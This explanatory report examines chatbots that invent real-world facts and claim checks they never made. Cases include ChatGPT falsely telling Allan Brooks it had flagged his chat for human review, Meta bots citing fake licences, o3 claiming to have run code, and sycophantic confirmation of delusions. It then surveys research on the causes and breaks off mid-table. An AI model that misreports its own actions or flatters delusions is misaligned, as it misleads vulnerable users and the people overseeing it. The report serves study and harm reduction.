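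Brooks had doubts from the start. According to the complaint, he asked for a reality check more than 50 times in four weeks. He once asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in "some role playing loop", and it replied that it was not role-playing and that he had cracked 1024-bit keys. The same reply mentions him debugging code on Windows, so he had apparently run real programs on his own computer. A program can run without errors and still break no encryption, but working code looks like proof to someone without the training to tell the difference. According to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Brooks had not finished high school and had told ChatGPT so.

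ChatGPT urged him to warn people about the supposed threat and helped him draft emails. He sent warnings to the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, among others. ChatGPT also recommended that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn so that recipients would take him more seriously. When the agencies didn't reply, it told him, "Real-time passive surveillance by at least one national security agency is now probable." Its only evidence was the lack of replies, which would also be expected if the agencies didn't think the emails were worth answering.

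After another chatbot helped Brooks see that the discoveries were false, he tried to report ChatGPT through ChatGPT. It told him that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted from the session and that the conversation was now "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". When he asked for proof, it claimed to have triggered a flag manually. None of this had happened. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who studied the full log, called this exchange "one of the most painful parts for me to read".

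The claim was convincing partly because OpenAI does have a review process. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes how automated systems and a trained team assess reports of problematic content. Users have to make these reports themselves, and OpenAI's help pages now direct them to the thumbs-down button under a message and an option for safety or legal concerns. ChatGPT could have pointed Brooks to a proper channel. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that even Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, began to wonder whether the chatbot had gained a new ability. He asked the company, which confirmed that the chatbot had not.

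Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the harm and enclosing excerpts. Adler found that their replies were mostly generic, with advice about personalisation settings. ChatGPT's false claim that it had acted did not stop Brooks from seeking help, but the support staff failed him too. A less persistent user might have believed ChatGPT and stopped. Brooks told NPR that he had suicidal thoughts and felt deep shame afterwards. He had no previous mental illness and is now in therapy. He sued OpenAI in November 2025.

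NPR also interviewed James, a man in New York State who came to believe that ChatGPT was alive. He spent $900 on a computer set-up so that he could free it from OpenAI. The company had not released the files that make up the model, so he could not have moved it to any computer he bought.

Chatbots have also claimed to be licensed professionals. Meta lets people build chatbots from a template, and some users have built therapists. In April 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported, in *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, that several of these characters claimed to be licensed and made up licence numbers when asked for their credentials. The evidence came from a journalist's tests, not from a patient who had been harmed. Users can easily check a licence number in principle, because American states keep registers of licensed therapists. But someone in distress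 may accept the number as proof, and an invented number could by chance belong to a real therapist.

ChatGPT allegedly acted as a clinician with Soelberg as well, giving him a supposed evaluation that found him sane. The law firm Hagens Berman makes this allegation in *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, which announces a second suit, brought for Soelberg's own estate. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT gave a man who was losing touch with reality a medical-sounding reason to trust his own judgement.

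In another case, an anonymous woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to write false clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous. He then sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). He allegedly asked for the reports, so the model was partly a tool for his harassment. The woman was not in the conversation and so could not correct the chatbot.

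### Lawsuits from the second half of 2026

Two suits filed in July 2026 resemble these cases but do not quite match them. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, had uploaded his medical records to ChatGPT and come to rely on it after doctors dismissed his symptoms. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It then allegedly advised him to stay in his recliner and told him that his dizzy spells would not be serious until he had eight to ten more. About two weeks later, he nearly died when blood clots reached both lungs. According to the complaint, his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

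Most of that is bad medical advice, but the figure of eight to ten episodes is closer to a fabricated claim about the real world. It looks like a clinical threshold calculated for him, and the complaint gives no sign that it had any basis. Because his records and earlier diagnoses were real, the number may have seemed to come from his own file.

Michael Lines alleges that weeks of conversations with ChatGPT led him to believe first that he was Jesus and then that ChatGPT was God. The logs show that ChatGPT persisted even after he said he was worried he was delusional, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). He survived a suicide attempt and logged back in a few days later, when, he alleges, ChatGPT tried to draw him back. He could not have checked its claims about God with a search or a visit. Like Gavalas in August,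 he had found the right explanation himself, and the chatbot talked him out of it.

The new Winters lawsuit concerns GPT-4o, an older model. Winters fell ill while using it in July 2025, and OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, so his case is weak evidence about the models people use now. But Etienne Brisson, who founded a support group for people harmed in this way, told the BBC that the group had also heard from users of newer models.

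### The cases compared

In the table, "logged" means that journalists or researchers have examined recordings or transcripts of the claim, "alleged" means that the account of it comes from a legal complaint, and "recalled" means that the account relies on the user's memory.

| Case | Claim | True element | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Hourican, Grok | xAI was discussing him and paying a firm to follow him; killers were coming (logged) | The staff, the firm and a drone | Went out at night with a hammer; nobody there |
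| Stein-Erik Soelberg, ChatGPT | A printer was spying on him and his mother was protecting it (alleged) | The printer and his mother | Killed his mother, then died by suicide |
| "Taka", ChatGPT | There was a bomb in his bag (recalled) | The bag | Left it at Tokyo Station; later attacked his wife |
| Thongbue Wongbandue, Big sis Billie | A real woman was waiting at a New York address (logged) | The city | Fell on the way to the station and died |
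| Micky Small, ChatGPT | Her soulmate would meet her at a set place and time (logged) | The beach and the bookshop | Went twice; severe distress |
| Allan Brooks, ChatGPT | It had reported the conversation to OpenAI (logged) | OpenAI's review process | No report made; suicidal thoughts after the episode |
| "Therapist" chatbots, Meta | They held professional licences (journalist's tests) | Licensing registers | No individual harm documented |
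| Scott Winters, ChatGPT | His spells were not serious until eight to ten more (alleged) | His medical records | Nearly died of blood clots |
| Michael Lines, ChatGPT | He was Jesus (alleged, with logs) | None | Survived a suicide attempt |

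## Why does a model report a check it never made?

ChatGPT reported sending Allan Brooks's conversation to a human reviewer, though it had no way to do so. Gemini reported looking up a number plate, though it had no vehicle register to search. Researchers have proposed several causes, which can act together. Some explain why a model guesses at all, and others explain why the guess takes the form of a finished check or fits the user's fears. The evidence ranges from a mathematical proof to psychologists' close reading of about 200 replies.

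### Guessing earns points

A language model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to imitate a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts it to give better answers, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to both stages. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

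Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays, for example, doesn't help with the next person's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's proof implies that a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Identifying the owner of a car parked outside a user's house is even harder, because the training text probably doesn't include that fact.

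Post-training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the model to guess, because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so even a wild guess is the better choice. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong.

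They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" when *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) > 0. Multiplying through by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*. To get the best expected score, a model should therefore answer exactly when its chance of being right, *p*, is above the stated threshold, *t*.

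For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance that the guess is right | Average score, right-or-wrong grading | Average score, 3-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

The arithmetic is correct, but how much these tests shape the chatbots people use is less certain, because developers also train on many other scores and the paper argues for the link without testing it. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

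The argument also explains why a model makes up an owner better than it explains why the model says "I ran the plate". But a test that scores only the final answer doesn't penalize an invented account of the work. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* makes a similar criticism of tests of tool use. When a tool returns nothing usable, an honest report of the failure and a made-up value get the same score, since neither is the right answer.

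### Learning the words without the act

People write "I've checked" and "running it now" in emails, support chats and detective novels, usually without showing the check itself. A model trained on this text learns how such reports sound. Training on tool use adds examples in which a real tool call comes before the report, which teaches the model to make calls but also gives it more practice at the wording. This explanation is plausible given how training works, but tracing a particular false report of a check back to particular training text would be very hard.

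Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, offers some support for this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing them.

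On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes reported running a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it in the model's internal computation. This closely resembles reporting a check that was never made. However, their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so they could have missed the calculation.

The best-known study of invented actions is *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the research lab Transluce. It tested a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, a user asked for a large prime number and then pointed out that o3's answer wasn't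 prime. The model's reply attributed the mistake to a copying error and didn't disclose that it had never tested the number.

Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models claimed checks they hadn't made more often than its GPT models did, and suggested two possible reasons. Reasoning models get much of their training on problems where only the final answer earns a reward, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe. The model's private reasoning also disappeared between turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had to make up an account or admit that it couldn't say. Both ideas fit the results, but Transluce didn't change the training to see whether the behaviour went away.

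Ordinary users also encounter this behaviour. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real chat logs in which models falsely claimed to have set a reminder or visited a link, or presented invented output as the result of running code. Some users objected. Others carried on without comment, and it is unclear from the logs whether they believed the claims.

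Two studies from 2026 show that a model's claim to have made a check depends heavily on the surrounding text. In Gurram's tests, some models wrote a request for a tool and then went on to the final answer, so the tool never ran. Many transcripts of tool use end with an answer, so the models were completing a familiar kind of document, and they wrote the part that depended on the tool without its result.

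The other study, *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that always returned an unusable result. When the result carried the status "error", the model never misreported it under the study's main instructions. When the status was "ok" but "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, 45.3% of replies either presented an unsupported value as the answer or gave a false reason for not answering. Not all of these were inventions, because repeating the unusable text as the answer also counted as a misreport. The status wasn't the only difference, since the error results also reported a server fault or a timeout. Content also affected the rate, which was only 3.5% when an "ok" result broke off before the value. Still, the model was less reliable when it had to recognise a failure from the content alone, which is consistent with a model that has learned what usually follows "error"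 but doesn't reliably work out whether it has evidence.

### Training for approval

Developers also train chatbots on what people like, and people tend to like agreement. This went wrong with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version aimed to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", as well as by flattering them. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), which republishes an investigation by The Observer, reports that when one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, the model congratulated them on taking control of their life.

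The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. But formal evaluations looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it released the update.

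The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company said in its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The episode is good evidence that a change in training can quickly make a widely used chatbot more agreeable. It is weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs-up button, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The update also cannot explain most of the known cases. Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, and Gavalas and Hourican were using other companies' models.

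Sycophancy explains some false checks better than others. Brooks wanted ChatGPT to file a report, and it said it had. Soelberg apparently suspected the printer, and ChatGPT allegedly confirmed that the printer was spying on him. But it is hard to believe that Gavalas wanted to hear that his father was a foreign agent.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction between agreeing with users by praising them and agreeing by mirroring their view of the world. A model that mirrors a frightened person's view may well produce bad news, because that person already believes they have enemies. In the study's tests, the amount of praise in a reply was a poor guide to whether the reply was dangerous. The original 2024 version of GPT-4o flattered the user only mildly but still accepted most of his delusional premises.

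### When a life reads like a novel

Luke Nicholls, the social psychologist at the City University of New York who led that study, thinks fiction is part of the explanation. Models learn from novels as well as from news and manuals, and events in a novel tend to revolve around the main character. In the BBC investigation republished by Hiru News, Nicholls says an AI can mix up fictional and real ideas. A user may then think the conversation is serious while the AI treats the user's life "as if it's the plot of a novel".

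On this account, the model reports a check it never made because the scene requires one. When a character in a thriller reads out a number plate, another character soon reports a result, and it is usually suspicious.

The evidence comes from an experiment with an invented user called Lee, who was depressed, withdrawn and increasingly convinced that reality was a computer simulation. A researcher played Lee in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. The team then sent a new message from Lee to five other models, preceded by none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it. They presented the earlier replies to each model as its own.

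Grok 4.1 Fast showed the clearest signs of treating a crisis as a story, sometimes from the first message. When Lee wrote that his reflection was a malevolent being, Grok confirmed a haunting and told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting Psalm 91 backwards. When he declared his love, Grok replied that it had no emotions. But when the researchers added plot details, such as a name for the chatbot and discoveries the two had made together, it declared its love in return.

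Before some of its most harmful replies, Grok wrote a short note to itself that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked him whether he was. According to the Pulitzer Center, Nicholls told The Observer that Grok had become an "improv partner", someone who accepts whatever the other person offers and adds to it.

The notes are the most direct evidence for the fiction account, but they aren't conclusive. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match the computation behind its answer, and the tests with added plot details were exploratory. Grok's guess was correct, since Lee was a researcher playing a part, but someone experiencing a delusion could send the same words, and a model can't tell the two apart without a follow-up question.

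If Nicholls is right, asking the chatbot whether the story is real may not help much. In August, Gavalas asked Gemini whether he was in a role-play, and it said no. A character in a thriller who asks whether it is all a game usually gets the same reply, so Gemini's denial could have been part of the story. It could also have been sycophantic, and the published exchange isn't enough to tell which.

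### The pull of the earlier conversation

A chatbot can only continue a story that it can still read. The original ChatGPT could read about 3,000 words at a time, so it soon lost access to the start of a conversation. Some models can now read hundreds of thousands.

The model uses this text through in-context learning, which means that it adapts its output to patterns in the text without any new training. If a chatbot has kept reporting discoveries about federal agents throughout a long conversation, a reader would expect another discovery next. The model builds its reply from likely continuations, so it is more likely to report another discovery than to break the pattern by admitting that none of them were real.

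Nicholls and colleagues saw this happen with Gemini 3 Pro when Lee wrote about thoughts passing directly between him and the chatbot. With no earlier conversation to read, Gemini replied, "Diagnostic result: Negative on the direct uplink." The answer was reassuring, but Gemini had run no diagnostic. When given all 116 turns of the earlier conversation, it said it could confirm the link. The team collected only one reply for each combination of model, history and message, so chance may have played a part, but Gemini's replies as a whole became more dangerous as the history grew.

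A newer model gave a similar result when tested on real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm and had current models write new replies to the users' messages. For GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages of history raised the share of replies that supported delusions by about four percentage points. The increase remained after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies had supported delusions, so the model's tendency to repeat its own past claims doesn't fully explain it. The user's messages or the length of the conversation may also contribute.

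A long history sometimes makes a model's replies safer instead of drawing it further into the story. In the experiment with Lee, GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 gave safer replies once they had some of the conversation to read. GPT-5.2 quoted Lee's earlier remarks back to him as warning signs and apologised for not having redirected him sooner. It isn't clear why GPT-5.4 got worse with a longer history while GPT-5.2 got better. One team used a single invented conversation and the other used hundreds of excerpts from real ones, and they scored the replies differently. It does seem clear that the history strongly affects a model's replies, and that whether it makes them better or worse depends on the model's training.

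### How a familiar name unlocks an answer

Despite all these pressures, models sometimes decline to answer. Anthropic found part of the reason inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in detail. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how one feature affects another.

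This model declines to answer by default. A group of connected features that leads to "I don't have enough information" is active unless something suppresses it. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known names becomes active and suppresses that group, so the model answers. When the question is about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the known-name feature stays inactive and the model declines.

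To test whether this feature caused the answer, the researchers switched it on artificially while asking about Batkin. Claude then said quite consistently that he played chess. Seeing the answer change when the feature is changed is much stronger evidence of cause than seeing the two occur together.

The same failure can happen without interference. If a name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person, the feature may still suppress the default. The model then proceeds to answer and makes up something plausible.

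Gavalas's conversations included many familiar names, such as the Department of Homeland Security, Boston Dynamics and Sundar Pichai, and Hourican's chatbot named well-known xAI executives. These names may have contributed to the models' confident statements about events they had no record of. This is speculation, because the experiment used short factual questions and a single Anthropic model, and Google's and xAI's models may work differently.

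Pressure to finish a sentence could also lead a model to answer when it would otherwise decline. Anthropic tricked Claude into starting a dangerous answer and found that features for grammar and consistency pushed it to finish the sentence. It refused only at the start of the next one. A reply that opens with "Checking the registration now" may create similar pressure to supply a result, though a full stop would also give the model a chance to change course.

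The character a model is playing also matters. In another experiment, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Claude's "I don't know" feature became stronger when Claude played a child, even for a question it could normally answer. A confident character, such as a spy or a security analyst, might have the opposite effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Lying, hallucinating or bullshitting?

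A lie is usually a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshitting, in which the speaker doesn't care whether the statement is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. The term "hallucination" suggests that the model has seen something that isn't there.

Anthropic uses Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for the cosine that Claude claimed to have calculated. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to chatbots that invent evidence for whatever the user believes. Its mathematical model of a sycophantic chatbot selects the reply that most strengthens the opinion the user has just expressed, whether or not the reply is true. This nearly matches Frankfurt's definition of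 bullshit as speech made without regard for the truth.

The case for calling such a report "lying" rests on signs that a model can tell when it has made something up. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report its own rule-breaking. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of that work, reports that a version of GPT-5 hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases across five hallucination tests, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. But in another 11% it confessed to a hallucination that hadn't happened, so part of its success came from confessing readily. A later confession also can't show that the model had the same information when it wrote the false answer.

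Everyday retractions are even harder to interpret. *The Polite Liar* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 p.m., then agreed at once and apologised when the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data. A sycophantic model would agree with the objection whether or not it was correct, so the apology may not be an admission of lying. When Brooks asked for proof that ChatGPT had reported the conversation, it described another action it hadn't taken instead of retracting the claim.

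"Hallucination" describes a wrong birthday reasonably well, because the model lacks the fact, but it describes a false report of a check less well. The model had no information about who owned the car, but it reported a lookup even though, in an ordinary conversation, the text it was processing contained none. Unless the relevant record is no longer available to the model, as with o3's private reasoning, the problem is that the model's claim didn't depend on the evidence it had. "Bullshitting" describes that best, as long as the word refers to how the model produces statements and doesn't imply that it has an attitude towards the truth.

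The choice of explanation affects what people try to fix. If a false check is a gap in knowledge, the natural remedy is to supply more facts or connect more tools, but o3's invented laptop and Gemini 2.5 Flash's misreported results suggest that this won't be enough. If it is a lie, researchers should look inside the model for a hidden belief that contradicts its words, which may not exist. If it is bullshit, the remedy is to change what training rewards and compare each claimed action with the log. Calling it a lie also risks blaming the chatbot, when the company chose how to train it and which tools to connect.

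## Why do users believe these claims, and what breaks the belief?

Most people who read "I've checked" in a chatbot's reply will assume the chatbot checked. That assumption is usually sound with other sources, such as a mechanic who says they tested the brakes. Hourican searched for the names Ani gave him, Small went looking for the bench, and Brooks asked for dozens of reality checks, so the users in these cases weren't simply gullible. But their checks couldn't show whether the story was true or invented.

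### How a belief builds up

Most of these users already had reasons to trust the chatbot. Brooks had asked ChatGPT whether his dog would die after eating shepherd's pie and had gotten weight-loss tips from it, NPR reports. James, who later tried to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, had used it like Google. Small had used it to outline screenplays. The BBC interviewed 14 people who had experienced delusions after using AI and found that their conversations usually began with practical questions, according to the report that Hiru News republished.

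A chatbot's good record on ordinary tasks is a reason to trust it on similar ones. The question of who is parked outside differs from requests for advice about dogs or screenplays, which are common in training text and produce answers that users can often judge. Still, it is hard to say how much the earlier use contributed to these users' beliefs, because nearly everyone starts with ordinary tasks, including the many people who never come to believe anything strange.

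A detail that users can confirm can make the whole story seem true. Hourican regarded the real names as "evidence" that xAI was discussing him. Gavalas found a real storage centre where Gemini had sent him. A detail that nobody can check may also make a story more convincing if it is specific enough. Small's soulmate was a fellow writer in Los Angeles named Aven, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. Such details make a story easier to picture, although each one is another claim that could be false.

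Coincidences can have the same effect. Ani said the drone over Hourican's house was part of the surveillance, and he says that being locked out of his phone "absolutely fuelled everything that came next". The BBC doesn't report that Ani predicted either event. A prediction would have been much better evidence, because a story about powerful enemies can explain almost any mishap afterwards, and most people have some mishap in any two weeks.

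Failed predictions weakened users' belief less than they should have. ChatGPT made excuses for the missing bench and the absent soulmate, as Gemini did for the useless door code, and each excuse explained away one failure and kept the story going. Small told NPR that she had heard "every excuse in the book", yet she went to the bookshop because the life ChatGPT described included everything she had worked for.

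Chatbots also turned users' doubts into support for the story. Gemini allegedly treated Gavalas's doubt as a symptom, but this is the only clear example of that response among these cases, and it comes from a legal complaint. When Brooks objected that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT praised him, saying this gave him a unique perspective. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that when Brooks later doubted ChatGPT's supposed report to OpenAI, the chatbot replied that his expressions of distress had automatically triggered an alert. This turned his complaint into evidence that the reporting system was working.

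### What is a confirmation worth?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives a way to measure what such evidence is worth. It is simplest with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that someone is watching her, or odds of 1 to 19. She asks a chatbot, which confirms her suspicion. She treats this confirmation as nine times likelier if the suspicion is true than if it is false, which would be right for a source that confirmed 90% of true suspicions and 10% of false ones. Her odds become 9 to 19, or about 32%. A second confirmation makes them 81 to 19, or 81%, and a third makes them 729 to 19, or about 97%.

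She has gone from a passing worry to near certainty in three messages. Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumptions are wrong. The chatbot can't see the street, and if it tends to agree with her, it might confirm her suspicion whether or not anyone is watching. In that case, the likelihood ratio is 1, and her belief should stay at 5%.

She may also be wrong to count the three messages as separate evidence. The first is in the conversation history when the model writes the other two, so they may only repeat it.

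| Confirmations | Each counts as new evidence | The first counts, the others repeat it | The chatbot would confirm either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 5% |
| 2 | 81% | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | 97% | 32% | 5% |

The same test applies to Hourican's search for the names. If xAI staff had really met to discuss him, the names would be real, say, 99% of the time. If Ani had invented the meeting, the names would probably still be real, say 90% of the time, because real names are easy to find. The likelihood ratio is 99/90, or 1.1, so finding real names should raise a 5% belief in the meeting to only about 5.5%.

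Finding that the names were fake would have been much more informative. On the same figures, fake names are ten times more likely if the meeting was invented (10%) than if it was real (1%), so a 5% belief in the meeting would fall to about 0.5%. The search was therefore a good way to catch a careless invention, but it could do little to confirm a true report. To confirm the meeting, Hourican needed a fact that only a reader of the logs could have known, and someone at xAI to verify it.

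Bayes' rule also helps explain why one failure didn't end these stories. The user who has reached 97% might next see a promised event fail to happen. If that failure is five times as likely when the story is false as when it is true, her belief drops only to about 88%. A second failure takes it to 61% and a third to 23%. But if she accepts the excuse that her enemies changed the plan, she may decide that the failure was just as likely if the story were true, in which case her belief doesn't fall at all.

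### A logical user can still spiral

The user in that example made a mistake about her source. Chandra and colleagues asked whether someone who reasons perfectly in every other way could still end up with a false belief, and built a mathematical model to find out. Their user wants to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

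1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts about the question. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. It reports one of them, accurately or otherwise.
4. The user updates her belief using Bayes' rule.

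The chatbot doesn't know the answer to the question. In an impartial reply, it reports one of the two facts at random. In a sycophantic reply, it makes whichever claim, true or false, most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

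At first the user doesn't know that the chatbot can be sycophantic. Each reported fact multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5). To become 99% sure of the false answer, which means odds of 99 to 1, she has to hear 12 more statements for it than for the true one, because 1.5¹¹ is only about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common at 10% sycophancy, and at 100% they occurred in half of the conversations. A user talking to a fully sycophantic chatbot gets no information about the world, so her early opinions determine which answer she becomes sure of, and she is wrong half the time.

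Chandra and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that made random claims. The random chatbot also caused spirals, but fewer at every setting above zero. A random false claim can push the user the wrong way, but the next claim is as likely to push her back. A sycophantic claim strengthens an opinion the user has stated, which makes her more likely to state it again, and the chatbot then supports it again.

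#### Two remedies

One remedy restricted the chatbot to true statements but let it choose which ones to report. Spirals became less common but still increased with sycophancy, and the increase was significant once the sycophancy rate reached 10%. Sycophancy still had an effect because a chatbot can usually support the user's false opinion without inventing anything. When she states that opinion, the chance that at least one of the model's two facts supports it is 1 − (3/5 × 3/5), or 64%, whereas an impartial chatbot would report a supporting fact only 40% of the time.

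Limiting a chatbot to true statements would probably do more against fabricated real-world claims than it does in the simulation. On a question like vaccine safety, a chatbot can select real facts that support the wrong conclusion. With Hourican, a chatbot limited this way could still have mentioned the drone and the real company, but it couldn't have claimed to have read xAI's meeting logs.

The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She still didn't know how often, so she estimated that from its replies while considering the original question. Spirals became much rarer, but they remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when the rate of sycophancy was between 10% and 50%. They declined from 60% upwards. The user can easily spot constant agreement and learns to ignore it, but a chatbot that sometimes agrees and otherwise informs her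 is harder to judge.

Combining the remedies didn't eliminate the problem either. The rate stayed below the rate for unwarned users, but it was significantly above the impartial baseline once sycophancy reached 20%. The truthful sycophant did more harm to warned users than the one that made things up. The researchers suspect that bias is harder to detect in a selection of true facts than in inventions.

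Chandra and colleagues point out that Brooks came to suspect ChatGPT was sycophantic but carried on anyway. They cite other studies in which some people noticed the flattery and found it acceptable or even pleasant.

#### An equation for the loop

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe a similar loop with an equation for how a belief changes over time. They write *H* for the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to the delusion, so zero means undecided and a positive number means leaning towards it. For a user with no built-in bias, the equation reduces to:

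d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*

The first term is the feedback. Its strength, *a*, is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys flattery, so there is no feedback if either is zero. The second term is the user's own tendency to become undecided again, and *r* sets its strength. When *H* is small, sinh *H* is almost equal to *H*, so the right-hand side is about (*a* − 2*r*)*H*. A slight suspicion therefore fades if *a* is less than 2*r*. If *a* is greater, the suspicion grows until the second term, which rises much faster when *H* is large, balances the first.

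In this model, strong and genuine outside evidence can reverse a belief that has already settled. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest testing for sycophancy by starting several separate conversations, leaning slightly toward one view in some and toward the opposite view in others. If the chatbot supports both views, its agreement is weak evidence for either. The test takes little effort and follows directly from the likelihood ratio, but someone who believes the chatbot is a captive friend may not want to try it.

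#### What the models leave out

Both papers rely on mathematics and simulation, without data from people. Chandra and colleagues give their simulated user a single source of information, so she can't talk to relatives, notice that emails go unanswered or see that a road is empty. Each statement she hears counts as the same small amount of evidence, whereas Gemini's story grew from a conscious AI to a robot shipment and a federal investigation. The model also leaves out any feelings she might have about the answer, whereas Small told NPR that she wanted a happy ending, and Hourican was grieving when he began talking to Ani every day.

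Reaching the 99% threshold isn't a clinical delusion either, since this user would change her mind given enough good evidence. Because the researchers chose their numbers arbitrarily, the model can't predict how many real users will spiral. It does show that careful reasoning doesn't fully protect a user who misunderstands how the chatbot selects what to say.

### Do real people react this way?

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a related idea on 557 people. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. A chatbot then supplied more examples. The true rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people first think of something narrower, such as "increases by two". The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it seems to confirm the guess but doesn't help people tell which rule is right. The sequence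 2-8-14 would show that the guess is wrong.

The chatbot used GPT-5.1, with different instructions for different groups.

| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
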